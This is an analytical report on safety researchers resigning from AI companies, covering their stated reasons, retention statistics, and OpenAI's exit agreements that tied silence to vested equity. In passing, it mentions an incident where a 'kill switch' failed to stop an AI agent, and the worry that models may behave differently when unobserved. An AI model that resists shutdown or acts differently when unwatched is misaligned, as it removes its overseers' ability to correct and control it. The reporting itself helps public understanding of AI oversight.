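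Vague resignation letters are easy to cite in support of claims their writers may not have intended. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes Sharma's sentence about pressure as an example of researchers leaving over the gap between what companies promise on safety and what they do when money is at stake. In that sentence, Sharma described himself and the whole of society in the same terms, and did not mention money or a broken promise. He may still have meant that gap, but nobody could ask him because he also announced a period of silence.

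Anthropic corrected the reports of his job title. The letter made no specific accusation for the company to answer. It contains almost no testable factual claims about Anthropic, so nothing that has come out since confirms or contradicts it.

### The race between companies

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence.

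Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to get there first because they believed no competitor would behave as responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble that people should not launch from a private company's chat channels.

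A reporter complained in Fortune (2026) that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon did make some suggestions, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report, reproduces with the rest of his thread. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American labs to agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it would happen anyway.

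Coxon qualified the accusation the next day in an interview with Axios (reported by Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that colleagues could be too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify pressing on.

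Coxon can consistently hold both views because he thinks building such systems in a race is irresponsible, however carefully people work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes a similar point. Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, but he didn't call the work fake. A reader who saw only the words "gambling with our lives" could easily have believed that he had watched Anthropic take dangerous shortcuts.

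Coxon knew Anthropic less well than OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares there vested. He had moved from OpenAI that same year because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety, according to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Four months is enough time to learn what colleagues believe, but it may not be enough to find out whether executives have ever overruled a safety team, particularly for someone who trained models and did not work on safety.

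His remark about many of OpenAI's staff may stand, but at least one of the company's leaders had thought about the stakes. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in the days before Coxon's resignation that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He called for a coordinated slowdown and for governments to intervene.

#### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

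Three Anthropic safety researchers supported Coxon in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, confirmed that he and others really believed AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. He wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" get one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

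Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on AI oversight, wrote the fullest reply, in a personal capacity. He said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. He wrote that developers can nudge models towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. Their plan, insofar as they have one, is to make models good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align the current ones. He added that many staff desperately wanted to slow down, and that he stayed because he hoped his research would make the worst outcomes less likely.

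These replies are stronger evidence than the resignation on some points. Hubinger and Marks work on alignment, so they know first-hand how good the methods are. They also still depend on Anthropic for their pay and careers, which gives them a reason to play down its problems. They confirm what Coxon said about staff beliefs, but they don't go as far as his charge that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger's remark about the company trying its best counts against that charge.

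Sceptics often suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that could end humanity must be powerful. Coxon denied that it was a "marketing stunt" and wrote that many executives are more alarmed in private than in the press. Hubinger's reply is hard to explain as advertising, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public gains little when its head of alignment science announces that it lacks a plan. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the remaining staff's replies more shocking than the resignation.

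The belief was already public. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing nothing hidden about what the industry's leaders think. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Marks's claim that the most senior employees are the most worried is more interesting, but it is his impression, and nobody has published data to test it.

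Marks and Coxon largely agree about the danger but made opposite decisions about their jobs. So a resignation doesn't mean that the person who left knew something worse than those who stayed. A worried researcher's decision to quit may depend more on whether she thinks she can do more good inside the company or outside it.

#### How the companies replied

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about Coxon's posts, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic had said shortly before that it was taking action to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

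Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then largely conceded the point. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, he said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Days after the resignation, Amodei published a proposal for the industry to slow down together. If paddo quotes him correctly, Amodei and Coxon mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether someone who accepts them should keep building AI while asking for a slowdown.

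#### Google DeepMind

Axios reported on departures from Google DeepMind in June 2026. Mills later referred to AI researchers, "particularly from Google", who had resigned over safety after years of work. She contrasted them with Coxon because they had presumably vested their shares before they left. She did not name them or quote their reasons, so this is weak evidence that researchers have also resigned over safety outside OpenAI and Anthropic, and it doesn't help to decide between the reasons that other leavers gave.

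### Working culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and wrote an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He was better placed than most leavers to judge how the company prepares a launch. The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches during his three and a half years there.

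Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and strengthens its safeguards. He thought this had worked well for chatbots, whose mistakes are mostly minor and reversible, but works badly for agents that act in the world, because their first serious mistake may already do great damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

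David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, compared AI companies with airlines in an NPR interview (transcript in WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). In his example, a mechanic who has slept badly may tick the wrong box, but the airline has other checks, so one person's error does not bring down the aircraft. Robinson said that AI companies do not yet have such a system of checks and that governments could require it.

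According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wanted companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields and to develop new science to make sure that more capable models will choose safely when nobody is watching. The first is much easier than the second. A nuclear engineer can teach an AI company about backups and careful planning, but a reactor does not behave differently during an inspection, so nuclear engineering has no ready-made way to make sure a model acts safely when unobserved.

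Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He felt that he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

The emails that Frenkel and colleagues described, in which executives put the launch date ahead of better monitoring, support him on the central point. The emails predate the attack, so their writers could not have known the outcome.

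OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and it has done both. It paused training in August, and in the week of Robinson's essay it shelved a new version of Astra after the model failed internal safety tests. The August pause came after a disaster, which is what Robinson would expect from a company that fixes problems as they arise. The shelved release is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company held the model back before the public could use it.

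Robinson was uneasy about more than safety. He told NPR that he had joined OpenAI to build useful tools, and had come to doubt that machines should take over people's work, a goal his former colleagues were enthusiastic about. He might therefore have grown unhappy there even if the company's safeguards had been excellent. Many of the other leavers probably had mixed motives too, and most resignation letters emphasize one reason more than the writer did in their own thinking.

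### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain

The people who publish their reasons are unrepresentative of those who leave. Someone who leaves for better pay or a shorter commute has little reason to explain it publicly, so public statements tend to make safety look like a more common reason than it is. But someone with a serious grievance may keep quiet because of a contract, unsold shares or the wish to work in the industry again. These two biases have opposite effects, and it is impossible to tell from the statements alone which is larger.

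The selection also distorts comparisons between companies. Six of the eight people left OpenAI, two left Anthropic, and none came from Meta or xAI. A company that hires few people who care about catastrophic risk will have few resignations over it, so xAI's absence from this group doesn't show that it is a good employer for safety researchers. Nearly half of its founding team has left. Anthropic recruits many people who care about catastrophic risk, yet Coxon was still one of its first employees to leave over AI risk.

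In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies (Nolan gives more than 1,300) signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories were self-selected, like the leavers who made statements, but most were still in their jobs. Their number makes it hard to dismiss the leavers' worries as those of a few malcontents.

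Many leavers join or found competitors, which gives them an interest in making their old employer look bad. Leike went to Anthropic within weeks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, also left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to Murati's Thinking Machines the following February, according to Obsolete. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI too, and the company's reputation for caution helps it hire and sell.

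Moving to a competitor can also be evidence of sincerity, since a researcher who thinks one company is careless will look for a more careful one. The motive matters less when others can check the claim, as with Leike's complaint about computing power. His remark about "shiny products" warrants more caution because readers have to rely on his judgement. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, which removes the motive to favour a competitor, although he kept his equity in OpenAI.

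Leavers who go to nonprofits have interests as well. Brundage later founded an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies, Kokotajlo runs one that publishes forecasts about dangerous AI, and Cunningham joined METR, which evaluates models. Each gains attention or funding if the public believes companies can't be trusted to examine themselves. But they may have chosen this work because of what they saw, so dismissing their testimony on these grounds would be a mistake.

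The size of a statement's audience is a poor guide to whether its claims are true. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's drew 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million in 48 hours. Leike nevertheless gave readers more that they could check than Coxon did. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference in views to timing, because opposition to data centres had made the public more receptive by September 2026. He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, whether true or false, seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

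A vague letter may still refer to a specific incident. Sharma could have written the same sentence whether he had no particular incident in mind or had one that his confidentiality agreement forbade him to describe. Leavers who want outsiders to be able to check their claims often have to wait for someone else to supply the figures or emails, as happened with Leike and Robinson. Current staff who supply them take a risk. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, citing violations of its policies on sensitive information.

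## Headcounts and retention rates: how many left and who replaced them

A headcount includes people who never said why they left, as long as someone knows who was on the team originally. The best-known count for OpenAI's safety staff comes from one former employee.

### Kokotajlo's estimate

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left, a loss of nearly half within several months. Goldman named ten people besides Kokotajlo who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, so there is little doubt about most of the departures.

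The starting figure of 30 is less certain. Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so he presumably relied on friends at the company for later information. He also decided who counted as working on AGI safety. His total is plausible, because Superalignment alone still had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May. OpenAI did not dispute his figures or offer others in its statement to Goldman. The 16 may also include people who had joined that year, in which case more than 14 had left.

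Two months after Kokotajlo's estimate, Meyer wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. This wording seems to include the people who kept ChatGPT and other current products safe, whom Kokotajlo had not counted. Meyer's figure is probably the same estimate with a broader label, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

### How many people leave these companies anyway

A 47% loss is hard to interpret without knowing how many other employees left. No university or government appears to publish retention rates for frontier AI companies. The research institute Epoch AI comes closest with *Leading AI companies*, which tracks total staff and archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings every day. But a company's total staff can grow even when half of one team leaves, and a job posting may be for a new position or a vacant one.

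The usual retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. Its talent report (SignalFire, 2025) ranked Anthropic first for retention. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the rates are the share of people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 and were still there two years later. Fortune (2025) described them as rates for employees hired "over the last two years". That would be a less useful measure, because many of those people would have had only a few months in which to leave.

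These rates are old, but there seem to be no newer ones. SignalFire (2026) gave no retention rates for AI companies in its next report, and the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer was still using the earlier figures in mid-2026.

In a more recent analysis, Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It compared how many people each company hired with how many left (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

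| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

A high ratio in the last column can result from fast hiring as well as from few departures. A company that hires 900 people and loses 150 has a ratio of 6, while one that hires 100 and loses 50 has a ratio of 2, even though it lost a third as many people. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 and has fallen a lot since then.

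Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction for this. OpenAI's research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year. If the company hires 5.7 people for every one who leaves, it gains 4.7 people per departure, so departures equal roughly 21% of its staff at the start of the year. The same calculation with Anthropic's growth of 152% gives about 7%. SignalFire's rates imply that about 18% of people left OpenAI each year, and 11% left Anthropic. The match is only approximate, since Zeki's growth rates are averages since 2022 and its ratios cover 2025 alone. Still, two commercial firms using different methods both find that people leave OpenAI considerably faster than Anthropic.

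Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind probably means nothing. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, so SignalFire probably tracked little more than a hundred people there, and two percentage points would be about two people. Meta's 64% retention rate presumably covers the whole company, since SignalFire notes that LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately.

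Anthropic has also grown a great deal since the employees in SignalFire's data joined. It had about 940 staff at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, according to its stock-market filing, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) summarises. More than four in five of its staff had therefore been there for less than two years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported that the investor Paul Kedrosky put the median time at the company at roughly nine months. Rapid hiring would produce the same figure even if nobody left, so it does not by itself show high turnover.

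### How surprising were 14 exits?

OpenAI's two-year retention rate of 67% implies that about 15% of staff leave in ten months, if they leave at a steady rate. That is a reasonable, perhaps slightly generous, allowance for ordinary turnover in the period Kokotajlo described.

Suppose, then, that each of 30 people had a 15% chance of leaving and that they decided independently. The expected number of exits is 30 × 0.15 = 4.5, so four or five departures would be ordinary. The probability of exactly $k$ exits is

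$$\binom{30}{k}\,0.15^{k}\,0.85^{30-k}$$

Summing this over $k$ from 14 to 30 gives a probability of about 0.0000386, or 1 in 26,000. Even if each person had a 25% chance of leaving, the probability of 14 or more exits would be only about 1 in 120.

The figure of 26,000 greatly overstates how surprising the departures were, mainly because colleagues don't decide independently. They have the same managers, hear the same news and are often friends. When Superalignment lost both its leaders and then closed, everyone on the team had a reason to reconsider staying. Colleagues also leave together when safety isn't the issue. Nolan describes four senior Google researchers who left together in August 2026 to launch a startup, and two scientists who followed the Nobel laureate John Jumper from DeepMind to Anthropic.

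Suppose instead that the 30 people form ten groups of three friends, and that each group stays or leaves together, again with a 15% chance of leaving. The expected number of exits is still 4.5, but 14 or more exits now require only five groups to leave, which happens about once in 100 cases. Real friendships are messier, but even modest loyalty between colleagues makes a mass departure hundreds of times more likely.

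The calculation also doesn't account for how this group came to public attention. Kokotajlo and Goldman discussed AGI safety staff after many of them had left. If many of OpenAI's data engineers had left instead, the article might have been about them. Pasricha gives OpenAI's headcount as 770, apparently in late 2023, which is enough for 25 groups of 30. If each group had a 1 in 100 chance of losing 14 or more members, the chance of this happening to at least one group would be about 22%.

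Other well-known AI teams have shrunk just as much. The AlphaFold2 paper, on predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, and 13 of them (45%) have left DeepMind, by Zeki's count. Meta lost a larger share. Its 2023 paper on the Llama model had 14 authors, and only three were still at the company about two years later, TechRepublic reported. Those losses took years, while OpenAI's safety group lost a similar share in months. But journalists had picked out these teams too, partly because so many people had left.

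The exits shouldn't be explained away completely. OpenAI had called Superalignment its main research bet in 2023, so outsiders had good reason to watch this group before anyone resigned. People who leave together may also share a serious reason for going. If a dozen researchers lose faith in the same executives, their decisions aren't independent, but they are still evidence about the executives. It's unlikely that 14 people left separately by coincidence, but the number of exits doesn't show whether they left over safety, out of loyalty to departing leaders, or for better offers from other companies.

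### How companies kept and replaced staff

OpenAI has spent heavily to keep its researchers. By the start of 2026, it had offered more pay in stock than its competitors, shortened the vesting schedule for new employees, and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI was responding to recruiters from rival companies, and nothing in the report suggests that it designed these measures for safety staff. Faster vesting can also make leaving cheaper, because an employee who resigns early keeps more of her shares.

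Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's largest offers in 2025. He said it would be unfair to pay one employee ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague, and that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which money can't buy. Loyalty to the mission may well explain some of Anthropic's high retention. But its employees also own shares that have risen greatly in value, so it is hard to tell how many would stay for the mission alone.

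Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear losing staff who come to see them as "the bad guys". If so, safety researchers have some influence even without a veto, because executives want to avoid resignations. That influence is weaker when replacements are easy to find, and a company whose research staff nearly doubles every year is clearly able to recruit.

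OpenAI has mostly filled its top safety jobs from within. When Lilian Weng left in 2024, the company promoted Johannes Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Jain, Heidecke's interim successor, was also an insider. Scandinaro was an exception. OpenAI hired him from Anthropic about ten months after the previous head of Preparedness stepped down. In August 2024, OpenAI also appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board.

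These appointments show that OpenAI kept someone in charge of safety, but not whether it replaced the 14 researchers, and the company has published no figure for that. New staff may also take a long time to learn what researchers pick up from testing several generations of a company's models, such as which tests gave misleading results and which managers act on a warning.

### Where they went

AI researchers often move to direct competitors. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to the Zeki figures in Nolan. SignalFire's 2025 report found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round, and nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. Part of this gap arose because Anthropic was then much smaller than the other two and had fewer people to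 lose.

People left DeepMind mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. Current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Safety researchers receive some of the same offers, so a move to a competitor isn't necessarily a protest.

Of the best-known safety staff who left in 2024, Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, Sutskever founded his own company, and Brundage chose independent policy work. According to Meyer, OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models, but he had not decided whether to accept because doing so might compromise his independence, or appear to.

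Whether safety work suffers when someone moves from one lab to another depends mainly on the kind of work they do. If an alignment researcher at Anthropic publishes a better way to detect deception in models, OpenAI can use it too. But someone who tests OpenAI's unreleased models or questions its launch plans can't do that from Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that the findings of safety-minded researchers who move to Anthropic and new ventures will have only a limited direct effect on OpenAI's models.

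Secrecy between labs makes the loss of a safety researcher greater. According to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites, DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo in 2025 on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and its new review process made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. If other labs do the same, a safety researcher who changes employer may leave her former colleagues waiting a long time to see her new results.

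The field is small, so each move matters. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worldwide work full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical safety work such as policy. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) writes that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. By the first estimate, 14 researchers would be about one in 43 of the world's technical safety staff. If they go to Anthropic, most of their expertise stays in the field. But if the most worried people all join the company with the best reputation for safety, fewer remain to object at other companies, where objections may be needed more.

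Some people return to a frontier company but not to safety work. Weng helped found Thinking Machines after leaving OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, The Information reported that she was going back to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems (Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026)). A company-wide headcount would record her return as a gain, but the safety team would gain only if her new job also involves making that process safe.

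### The missing comparison

No published data compare the departure rate of safety staff with that of other employees at the same company. Kokotajlo counted only safety staff, while SignalFire and Zeki counted much larger groups and published no separate figures for safety teams.

Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026) names Heidecke and Achiam among the year's senior departures from OpenAI. It also names seven people from product, marketing and commercial roles, two of whom stepped back for health reasons. This suggests that OpenAI's leadership was unstable well beyond safety, but the article doesn't say how many senior people each part of the company had, so we can't calculate departure rates from it.

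A proper comparison would start with everyone who worked on safety on a date chosen before anyone left, and a similar group of researchers who trained models. After two years, it would record how many in each group had resigned, moved to another team or lost their jobs. A retention rate alone would not distinguish Brundage, who chose to leave, from the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). It also would not show the moves of Superalignment members who joined other teams within OpenAI, although Kokotajlo said that some of them could continue similar work there.

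Outsiders could start with author lists, as Zeki did for AlphaFold2. They could compare the people named on a company's safety papers from one year with those named on its other research papers from the same year, checking where both groups work now. This would miss staff who rarely publish, such as those who write thresholds or monitor misuse. The companies already have complete records and could publish the two rates without naming anyone.

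## Leaked exit papers: how OpenAI tied silence to earned equity

Few of the people in Kokotajlo's count explained publicly why they had left OpenAI, and a contract revealed in May 2024 might have kept some of them quiet. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. On 22 May, the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's second article with the exit papers, so anyone can check most of the story against OpenAI's own contracts.

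### Powers over units that staff had already earned

OpenAI's staff held their PPUs through holding companies called Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets the common four-year vesting schedule with a one-year cliff. OpenAI kept an unusual amount of control over the units after they had vested.

| Power | When OpenAI could use it | What happened to vested units |
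|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for not signing | The leaver did not sign a general release within 60 days | They fell to zero |
| Cancellation after removal | Mainly if OpenAI decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, or if it had cause against them | They could fall to zero |
| Forced redemption | At any time after the person left | OpenAI bought them back at fair market value |
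| Exclusion from tender offers | Whenever OpenAI organised or approved a sale | The holder kept them but could not sell |

Vox described the second power as covering any employee OpenAI dismissed. The clause is narrower, because OpenAI needed one of three grounds. But "materially adverse" is loose enough that a persistent public critic would have had reason to worry.

Even redemption at fair market value would have cost a former employee any later rise in the price. Investors valued OpenAI at a little over $80 billion in early 2024 and at $157 billion that December, according to Fortune (2024). Someone OpenAI bought out in the spring would have missed most of that gain.

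OpenAI relied on the first power in its exit papers. The agreement called for "a general release of claims", which a new employee could easily have taken for a formality. But the release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could wait until someone resigned before showing them what else it wanted in the document.

### The exit letter and the release

When an employee resigned, OpenAI (2024) sent a letter about final pay, health insurance and returning the laptop. In the middle of it, the company stated that anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The letter did not mention criticism of OpenAI.

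The promise not to criticise OpenAI was in a separate document, the release. In return for signing, the leaver kept her vested units and received nothing else. She gave up every legal claim that had arisen during her employment, including claims for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. She also agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".

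This clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. A lawyer might argue that a sober, factual warning is not "calculated to harm" anyone's reputation, but a former employee who relied on that argument would have risked her equity. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity units, damages and its legal fees.

She also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, her tax adviser and her immediate family. If a reporter asked why she wouldn't comment on OpenAI, she could not safely say she had signed a non-disparagement agreement.

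The release still allowed her to give information to government agencies and take part in their investigations, exercise her rights under labour law, and speak about sexual harassment. A departing employee with a safety concern could therefore go to a regulator, but not to the public.

Parts of the document look like a reused template. Two numbered paragraphs are blank, and another refers to non-competition obligations that aren't in the text. These leftovers make it somewhat less likely that someone at OpenAI drafted the document with safety critics in mind, but reusing a template does not explain why the company made vested equity depend on signing it.

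### Seven days to sign, and a second threat

The Aestas agreement gave a departing employee 60 days to deliver a signed release, but the release became void if she did not sign it within seven days. After that, she would have needed OpenAI to choose to send another release in order to use the remaining 53 days.

Vox reviewed two cases in which OpenAI used the seven-day deadline. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative repeated that the company required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Piper asked four employment law experts about this. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

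According to Vox, most former employees gave in. One refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him in new papers that if he didn't sign, he couldn't take part in future tender offers or any other sale the company arranged.

This was nearly as serious as cancellation, because he could not sell to a buyer of his own without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI warns on its website that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void. OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

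OpenAI already treated former staff worse in these sales. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees also typically had to wait months longer to sell. If there were one sale a year, a current employee with $6 million in units could have sold them all at once, while a former employee with the same amount would have needed three years.

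When Vox asked about the threat, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but did not say whether OpenAI had shut anyone out. A month later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was ending a rule that excluded former staff who worked for competitors. At least under its written rules, then, OpenAI had treated former staff differently depending on where they worked.

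### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, is the best-known person to have refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) both put the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value, but thought it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

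These figures suggest that the family had about $2.35 million, of which only $350,000 was outside OpenAI. The amounts are approximate because the units had no market price. He could have kept everything by signing and staying silent, but he refused and risked being left with the $350,000.

The offer was worth $2 million only to someone prepared to stay silent for life. He could have signed and criticised OpenAI anyway, but the company could then have pursued him for the units, damages and legal costs, which might have left him worse off than if he had refused.

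After refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. But he had not agreed to the release's secrecy clause, so it was much easier for him to tell people what OpenAI had asked him to sign.

He wrote afterwards that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. At the time, he thought he had given up the money. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, even if they had refused to sign, so he presumably kept his. But OpenAI made that promise only after the press had reported the policy, so he could not have counted on it in April.

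### What the executives knew

Sam Altman responded on X the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the company's exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

All three signatures on the last page of the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, are Altman's. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested he did know about the cancellation clause. That goes a little too far, since chief executives sign long agreements drafted by lawyers, and he could have signed this one without reading as far as the clause, which is on the 51st page. If he had read the clause, he would have learned that leavers could lose their units, but not that OpenAI would demand their silence, because it mentions only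 a release of claims.

The signatures do show that he had formally approved the power he later said he had not known about. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statements contradicted the documents.

Jason Kwon would find it harder to plead ignorance, because he was general counsel when he signed an exit letter that stated the requirement in one plain sentence. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, also signed the letter. Vox reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release.

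Kwon told staff in an internal message that the provision had been in place since 2019. He wrote that the team had caught it about a month before the message and that the delay was his fault. By that account, OpenAI's lawyers had known about the problem since about April, the month Kokotajlo left, but the company announced no change until after Vox's first article.

OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements before it tied them to equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, dates the agreements to at least 2017. A former employee who replied to the post had worked for OpenAI that year, when it was only a nonprofit. He had signed one but had no equity to lose. This fits Kwon's date, because OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and began paying staff in units.

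### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit papers. OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from the ones they had signed, unless the clause was mutual.

The wording of the emails varied. In some, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In others, it released people only from the non-disparagement terms and the non-solicitation terms, which bar former employees from recruiting ex-colleagues or approaching the company's business contacts. One recipient pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only by a document both sides had signed, so the legal status of an email was unclear. But after such a public promise, OpenAI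 would have looked terrible if it had sued anyone, and would probably have struggled to win.

The former employee from 2017 wanted to announce that OpenAI had released him, but realised that the secrecy clause still barred him from saying he had ever been under an obligation. He wrote to the human resources department and received permission before saying anything in public.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly confirmed their release. It expressed particular concern about former staff who now evaluated AI models or advised governments. It asked everyone free of the terms to say so, because each announcement would make the others' silence more revealing.

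Several people on their list replied that they had never signed. Piper also replied, saying she was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the change, and all later told her they were free. People who left before 2019 did not reliably get the email, but could get a release by asking. Her evidence is better than the count of five, because most people who didn't want to criticise OpenAI would not bother to announce that they were allowed to.

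By her account, the mutual agreements that stayed in force included Ilya Sutskever's and probably those of the OpenAI leaders who had left to found Anthropic. What these people have not said about OpenAI is therefore weak evidence of what they think of it.

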